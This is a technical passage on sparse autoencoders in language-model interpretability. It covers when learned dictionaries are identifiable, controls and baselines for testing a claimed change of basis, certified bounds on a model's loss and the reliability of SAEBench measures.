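The testbed in *Sparse Transformer* is a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the 8 most active for each token, so the block's output is exactly a sum of 8 known vectors, against which a learned dictionary can be checked. The neurons also look like units the model uses. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.61 in an ordinary model with the same loss, and about a dozen of them were enough to reproduce the prediction on most test prompts.

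An SAE trained on one block's output had the correct number of directions and active features. Its normalised squared error was 3.8%, but the average cosine between each true vector and its closest feature direction was 0.465, compared with about 0.27 by chance. The transcoder reached an error of 1% and a cosine of 0.709. It had the same mathematical form as the block, so an exact copy was possible, but training did not produce one.

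Here a correct dictionary exists, and standard training misses much of it despite a low error. In ordinary language models, however, MLP outputs are not constrained to be sums of so few vectors.

### Why a wrong dictionary can reconstruct well

Suppose a model has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which always occur together, and neither coefficient is ever more than twice the other. The directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), scaled to length 1, can then reconstruct every activation perfectly with two positive coefficients. For the activation (3, 4), the true coefficients are 3 and 4, and the alternative ones are about 1.5 and 3.7. The alternative coefficients add up to 5.2 instead of 7, so an L1 penalty would favour the wrong dictionary.

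We can distinguish the two dictionaries only on activations in which one feature is much stronger than the other or occurs alone. For (5, 0), the wrong dictionary leaves an error of 2.2, or 45% of the activation's length. But if such activations make up 1% of the data and are about as long as the rest, the wrong dictionary's squared error is only about 0.2% of the total squared length.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, work out when this can't happen. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same directions and coefficients, apart from the order and signs of the features. One of their conditions is

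(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Df‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

where D is the matrix of feature directions and f is any list of coefficients that uses only features active in one or other of two observed activations. A small δ means that these directions are close to perpendicular, so no combination of them nearly cancels out. The features must also occur in varied enough combinations, which the two features in the example do not.

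Under these conditions, if two SAEs reconstruct every activation with an error of at most ε, the differences between their dictionaries and coefficients shrink to zero as ε does. Real SAEs have errors well above zero, so the theorem shows what would help SAEs agree but guarantees little about existing dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders using the same dictionary can be equally accurate and still pick different features for the same activation, as with the two descriptions of (4, 3) in the earlier toy dictionary.

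### Would better training find one dictionary?

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE step by step to meet their conditions. They allowed negative coefficients, added a penalty that keeps δ small, and replaced the encoder's single pass with five. On artificial data, this raised the agreement between runs from 0.61 to 0.999. Most of the gain came from allowing negative coefficients, which the artificial data contained and an ordinary TopK SAE can't produce. On Pythia 160M, the results were mixed. The last column shows how many of the features active in either run were active in both:

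| SAE | Squared error | Cosine between matched directions | Active features in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 63% |
| Penalty added | 0.179 | 0.86 | 53% |
| Five-pass encoder added | 0.148 | 0.80 | 38% |

The version with the lowest error was the least consistent between runs. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, meaning that a good solution may exist but training does not reach it.

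Choi and colleagues had more success without a learned encoder. For each activation, they search step by step for the best sparse coefficients under an L1 penalty, then recompute the sizes of the chosen coefficients without the penalty to undo shrinkage. They update the dictionary only after this, and discourage very similar directions from being active together. The method recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings they tried, including those where ordinary SAEs failed.

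Choi and colleagues then tested the method on GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and two image models. Across different runs, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.84 and matched coefficients had an average correlation of 0.78, compared with about 0.71 and 0.57 for six types of SAE. However, the best SAE on direction agreement was only 2% behind, and the new features were no better for classifying texts. The method also takes more compute, and they haven't tested it on large models.

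*Aligned Training* (2026) makes a smaller change, fixing the dot product of each encoder row with its own feature direction at 1. This also made TopK dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B agree more closely throughout training.

These results are evidence that SAEs can disagree even when there are definite features to find. Current training misses dictionaries that exist, and changing it makes separate runs agree more. But runs have agreed almost perfectly only on artificial data, not on real activations. Choi and colleagues suggest that real models may have more features, with more uneven frequencies, or that their activations may not be sparse sums of directions at all. Where a model represents something on a curve, as with the days of the week, many sets of directions cover it equally well, so there is no single correct set that better training could find.

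Both explanations are probably partly right. The features that reappear in nearly every run probably reflect real structure in the activations, while many of the others depend on how training happened to divide up a shared region. On Choi and colleagues' artificial data, agreement between dictionaries had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, but even a feature that always reappears could be wrong. An SAE with too low an L0 blends features that tend to occur together, and different runs could well learn the same blends.

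## How should a claimed change of basis be tested?

A change of basis can preserve the activation, the model's predictions or its computation, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. Before running any tests, the researcher should state which one the claim concerns, at which layer, on what kind of text and with how many coefficients per token. One set of texts should be used to fit means, principal components and dictionaries, and a separate set should be used for the test. Each document should go entirely into one set, because passages from the same document resemble each other.

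### Controls with known answers

The simplest control reads the activation and writes it back unchanged, which should give a KL divergence of zero. If it doesn't, the code probably reads and writes at different points or changes the number format. Many models run in 16-bit formats while their SAEs run in 32-bit. bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. Running the controls in 32-bit makes other mistakes easier to see.

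The next test rotates the whole residual stream by a random orthogonal matrix and adjusts the weights to match. Once rotated back, every layer output should have a cosine similarity of 1 with the original, up to rounding. This catches a forgotten bias, an unfolded normaliser scale or a comparison in the wrong coordinates. A second run should leave one matrix unadjusted on purpose. If that run also passes, the test is too insensitive to be useful.

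Another control that should fail is a shuffled dictionary, in which each coefficient multiplies some other feature's direction. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) shuffled each SAE's dictionary with one fixed random permutation. This kept the number and sizes of the active coefficients the same, but it raised the model's loss substantially more than the unshuffled dictionary did in all three models they tried.

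Adding the reconstruction error back after decoding restores the activation exactly for any dictionary, even a random one, so it checks only the code.

### Baselines with the same number of coefficients

A score means little until we know what a cheap method would get. The obvious baseline is principal components, but there are two versions. One uses the same leading components for every token, while the other picks the largest for each token, as an SAE picks features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares both with an SAE at 64 coefficients. The table shows the share of variance missed, leaving out the dominant direction PC1:

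| Model | Same 64 components | 64 largest per token | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 44% | 21% |

In GPT-2, nearly half of the SAE's advantage over fixed components comes from choosing which directions to use. The SAE also has more directions to choose from, so a fair comparison needs a random dictionary of the same size. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows how much this baseline can vary across collections of vectors that summarise satellite data. In one collection, 16 directions chosen from 1,024 random ones explained 78% of the variance, against 70% for the first 16 principal components. In another, the figures were 54% and 52%, and a trained SAE explained 91.6%.

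Even with the same number of coefficients, a sparse dictionary needs more information per token than fixed principal components, because it must also record which directions are active. For 64 active directions out of 16,384, this takes about 600 bits on top of the coefficients themselves.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training the partly random baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the candidate, using several seeds, and comparing them with the candidate on each measure separately. It also recommends drawing frozen feature directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary with directions drawn this way explained 56% of the variance, compared with 40% for directions drawn uniformly and 89% for the trained SAE. The baselines also need checking, because any candidate would look good beside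 one that failed to train. One frozen JumpReLU dictionary for Llama 3 8B explained 0% of the variance and classified texts at exactly chance level, which looks like a failed training run.

Encoders can also confuse a comparison between dictionaries, since a good dictionary may have a poor encoder. One remedy is to give all the dictionaries the same encoder, such as orthogonal matching pursuit, which Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, describes as follows:

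1. Start with the activation minus the decoder's offset, and call this the remainder.
2. Select the direction whose dot product with the remainder has the largest absolute value.
3. Recompute all the selected coefficients by least squares, and subtract the resulting sum from the original vector to get a new remainder.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k directions are active.

With the toy dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (3, 4.5), the method first selects the third direction with a coefficient of 5.4, leaving a residual of (−0.24, 0.18). If k is 2, it then selects (1, 0), and the exact solution is 5.625 times the third direction minus 0.375 times the first. An ordinary SAE can't produce that negative coefficient. If we select by the largest positive dot product instead, we get 5 times the third direction plus 0.5 times the second, which is also exact. The two rules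 selected the same directions in the trained dictionaries that Mendoza-Smith examined, but the report should still specify which rule the test uses. It should also include results with the SAE's own encoder, because people will use the encoder's coefficients to interpret the model.

### Where to measure and what to report

| Where | What to report |
|---|---|
| The activation | Cosine after centring and without dominant directions; length ratio; relative error |
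| The next layer's update | Cosine and relative error of the update alone |
| The final prediction | KL divergence; rise in loss; share of tokens whose most likely next token changes |

For the activation, plain cosine is misleading when all tokens share a large component. Let μ be the mean activation and let the columns of V be the dominant directions, as perpendicular vectors of length 1, all estimated on the fitting set. With P = I − VVᵀ, the corrected score is

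cos(P(x − μ), P(x̂ − μ))

Suppose μ is (100, 0, 0), the activation is (100, 8, 6) and the reconstruction is (100, 8, 0). The plain cosine is 0.998. After centring, the vectors are (0, 8, 6) and (0, 8, 0), and their cosine is 0.8. A method that always returns the mean gives a vector of zeros after centring, so its cosine is undefined. The code should count this as 0 and not skip the token. The rule for choosing V, for example "every direction with over 20% of the variance", should be fixed before any scores are computed. Otherwise one can keep removing directions until the score looks right. The relative error on the full activation should still be reported separately, since the dominant directions may affect the model's output.

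Measuring the next layer's update means running that layer on x and on x̂ and comparing only what it adds to the stream, not what both runs carry forward. The final prediction also depends on every later layer, including any that correct or amplify the error.

An average can hide large errors on a few tokens. A mean KL divergence of 0.05 could come from 0.05 on every token, or from 0.01 on 99% of tokens and 4 on the rest. A test should therefore also report the average over the worst 1% of tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* finds that in Qwen-2.5-7B, the 1.9% of tokens with the largest activations had 18 times the squared error of ordinary tokens, even outside PC1, and so contributed about a quarter of the total. In GPT-2, the tokens with large activations had less error than ordinary ones, so the worst tokens aren't always the ones with massive activations.

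The uncertainty should come from documents, not tokens. If n tokens come from each document and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)ρ

With 128 tokens per document and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 7.35, so the true interval is 2.7 times as wide as the naive one. The usual solution is to resample whole documents with replacement, recompute the score each time, and take the middle 95% of the results. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this 1,000 times with 75 articles, and in one experiment also resamples the training seeds. Resampling seeds is necessary if the claim is about a training method and not just one dictionary.

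Put together, the procedure looks like this:

```
write down the claim, layer, texts, k, measures and thresholds
split the documents into a fitting set and a test set
on the fitting set, estimate mu and V and fit every method

controls that must pass:
    unchanged activation
    rotated model with adjusted weights
    reconstruction plus error
controls that must fail:
    rotated model with one matrix unadjusted
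    shuffled dictionary

for each method in
        mean, fixed PCA, per-token PCA, random dictionary, trained SAE:
    for each test document:
        x  = activations at the chosen layer
        xr = reconstruction of x with k coefficients per token
        compare xr with x
        compare the next layer's update from xr with that from x
        compare the final predictions from xr with those from x

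report the mean and the worst 1% of tokens for every measure
resample whole documents for 95% intervals
compare the intervals with the thresholds
```

The mean uses no coefficients, so it serves as a floor and not as an equal competitor.

### Setting the thresholds

Researchers have to set thresholds before they see the results, because the procedure makes many comparisons and some can pass by luck. If 20 independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. With several layers, measures and values of k, anyone who sets the threshold afterwards can nearly always find a version of the claim that passes.

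No single threshold suits every purpose. Someone who uses a feature to find Korean texts needs it to fire at the right times and can tolerate a large reconstruction error. Someone who wants to rule out a rare behaviour should care mostly about the tokens with the largest errors. *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, found a similar conflict in the choice of L0, because increasing the number of active features improved reconstruction but often made the features harder to interpret. It advises against combining its measures into one score, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

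To judge whether a reconstruction preserves predictions, one can start with the increases in loss that people already accept. According to the figures given earlier, storing Llama 2 70B in 4 bits raises its loss by at most about 0.13 nats. A reconstruction that raises the loss by several times that amount would be hard to describe as preserving the model's predictions, although even 0.13 nats may be too much for some uses.

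### When the claim concerns computation

Tests of the claim that a rewritten layer works like the original should also include the perturbation test described earlier. The added vector should be subtracted from both models' responses before computing the cosine, so that a rewritten layer that does nothing gets no credit.

One can test an SAE by changing a few features and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as their meaning predicts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a well-controlled example on subject-verb agreement. The researchers replaced five features' coefficients in one sentence with those from a sentence whose subject differed in number (singular or plural). They counted the edit as a success if the model then preferred the other verb form and a similar edit from a sentence with a different non-subject noun changed nothing.

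Editing five features chosen from the 50 ranked most important never succeeded in GPT-2 or Pythia 1.4B. When the ranking excluded features that overlapped with PC1, the success rates were 9% in GPT-2 and 32% in Pythia 1.4B, compared with 0% for random features. But doubling the strength of the edit raised those two rates to 49% and 73%, so the strength also needs to be set in advance.

### A certificate for predictions

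In June 2026, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal proposed a formal version of the prediction test. It gives an upper limit on the original model's average loss on a kind of text, called its risk, using measurements of the model with an SAE spliced in. They call the spliced model the proxy. If R(M) is the model's risk, the central inequality is

R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δη

On any text, the model's loss is at most the proxy's loss plus the absolute difference between the two. Averaging over texts gives R(M) ≤ R(full proxy) + ε, where ε, the reconstruction loss gap, is the average of that absolute difference.

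The last term accounts for features that did not fire on the calibration set. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal first run the SAE on this set and list every feature that fires. The proxy in the inequality can use only the listed features. It matches the full proxy unless a new text activates an unlisted feature, which happens with probability η. The losses of the two proxies then differ by at most Δ.

Δ exists only if the loss has a maximum, and ordinary cross-entropy has none. Mixing the model's predictions half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary creates one. A perfect model then has a loss of about 1 bit per token, and Δ is about 17 bits for Llama 3 8B. The final limit also includes an allowance for the limited size of the test sample, so that it holds with 95% confidence. This allowance shrinks as the sample grows.

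For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, with 10,000 test sequences of 32 tokens, the sum is

6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 ≈ 7.92 bits

The terms are the proxy's loss, the loss gap, the allowance for unlisted features and the sampling allowance. Guessing uniformly would give 16.97 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is below that level, and all three of their models meet this standard:

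| Model and SAE layer | Model's loss | Proxy's loss | Certificate | Stricter certificate | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 8.28 | 10.4 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, 12 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 7.72 | 12.4 | 17.97 |
| Llama 3 8B, 30 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 7.92 | 13.7 | 16.97 |

The stricter version adds a penalty for the number of same-size feature lists one could have chosen. The penalty isn't necessary when the list is fixed before the test, but it serves as a stress test.

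The calibration set has to be large enough. With 280,000 calibration tokens, 24.7% of the Llama test sequences needed an unlisted feature and the certificate was 12.05 bits. With 2.24 million, the share fell to 0.3%. The certificates still held with 15% of the test tokens replaced at random, but not on text made entirely of random tokens.

Depth made a large difference in Llama. The table shows the certificate with an unlimited test sample, and how often the full proxy's most likely next token matched the model's:

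| SAE layer | Loss gap (bits) | Certificate, unlimited sample | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 0.8% |
| 12 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 14.7% |
| 16 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18.1% |
| 20 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36.2% |
| 24 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 46.6% |
| 30 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

At layers 4 to 16, no amount of test data could bring the certificate below the value for a uniform guess. This is partly because errors from early layers pass through more of the model and grow. But the early reconstructions also did more damage after only one or two further layers, so the reconstructions themselves seem to be worse. Depth made little difference in GPT-2 Small.

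Some of the damage in Llama may come from the test settings. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept 64 features per token for every model, but the Llama SAEs were built to use 192, and TopK dictionaries tend to be tuned to the number of features used in training. At layer 30, the stricter certificate needed about 61,000 test sequences with 32 features per token but only about 1,000 with 128.

A certificate is non-vacuous if its limit is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is a very low standard. The limit is roughly the model's loss plus twice the loss gap, because the gap is included in the proxy's loss and added again as ε. For Llama, the gap could be as large as about 5.8 bits before the limit reached the loss of a uniform guess. The SAE at layer 20 meets this standard, yet splicing it in cut the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending from four, from 63% to 44%.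 The size of the certificate is therefore more informative than whether it is non-vacuous.

This test helps separate the sources of damage, but measuring the model directly gives a tighter bound on its loss. The test does not show whether features have meanings or whether the model uses them, and its results apply only to text like the test sample. Because it compares losses, it can also miss changes that KL divergence would detect.

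### Can a standard benchmark replace this?

*SAEBench* offers eight ready-made measures. Four have appeared already: loss recovered, automated scoring of feature descriptions, sparse probing, and the editing test, which is called RAVEL. The other four are:

- Feature absorption: does a general feature have arbitrary gaps? A feature for words starting with S might miss a few such words because more specific features have taken them over.
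- Unlearning: does suppressing certain features remove knowledge of one subject, such as hazardous biology, and leave the rest?
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): a classifier has learned to rely on gender when it should detect profession. Does removing a few gender features correct it?
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): does removing the features for one class damage only that class's classifier?

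*SAEBench* applied these tests to over 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that better reconstruction did not reliably improve other results. For instance, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than the best designs but separated concepts better.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the benchmark itself. Chanin, who is also one of its authors, ran each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the results, two SAEs scored once each need to differ by about 3.93s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. A second experiment shuffled the feature directions of an SAE and left its encoder alone:

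| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | Score, intact SAE | Score, shuffled directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.012 | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Feature descriptions | 0.016 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.004 | 0.697 | 0.290 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.031 | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 features | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.004 |

The differences come from a larger SAE at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, so they are only a guide to the scores beside them. Probing and description scores depend only on when features fire, so an SAE whose directions are completely wrong gets the same scores. They therefore can't support a claim about a change of basis. TPP depends on the directions too, but its score is barely larger than its noise.

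To test whether the measures track true features, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Sparse probing scores generally rose as the learned directions matched the true ones more closely, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts the SAEs had room to learn. The correlation was −0.03 for TPP with 10 features. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 features and −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 features, an SAE built from the true directions scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. In Gemma, SCR and TPP scores with 500 features also fell as training went on. Chanin recommends using neither SCR nor TPP.

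Small improvements are hard to detect with any of these measures. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant scored best with each seed. The most dependable of the remaining measures was a version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of five, which suggests that more data would improve the others. These results come mainly from one language model and one family of artificial data, but the shuffling control takes little enough compute to repeat on any SAE.
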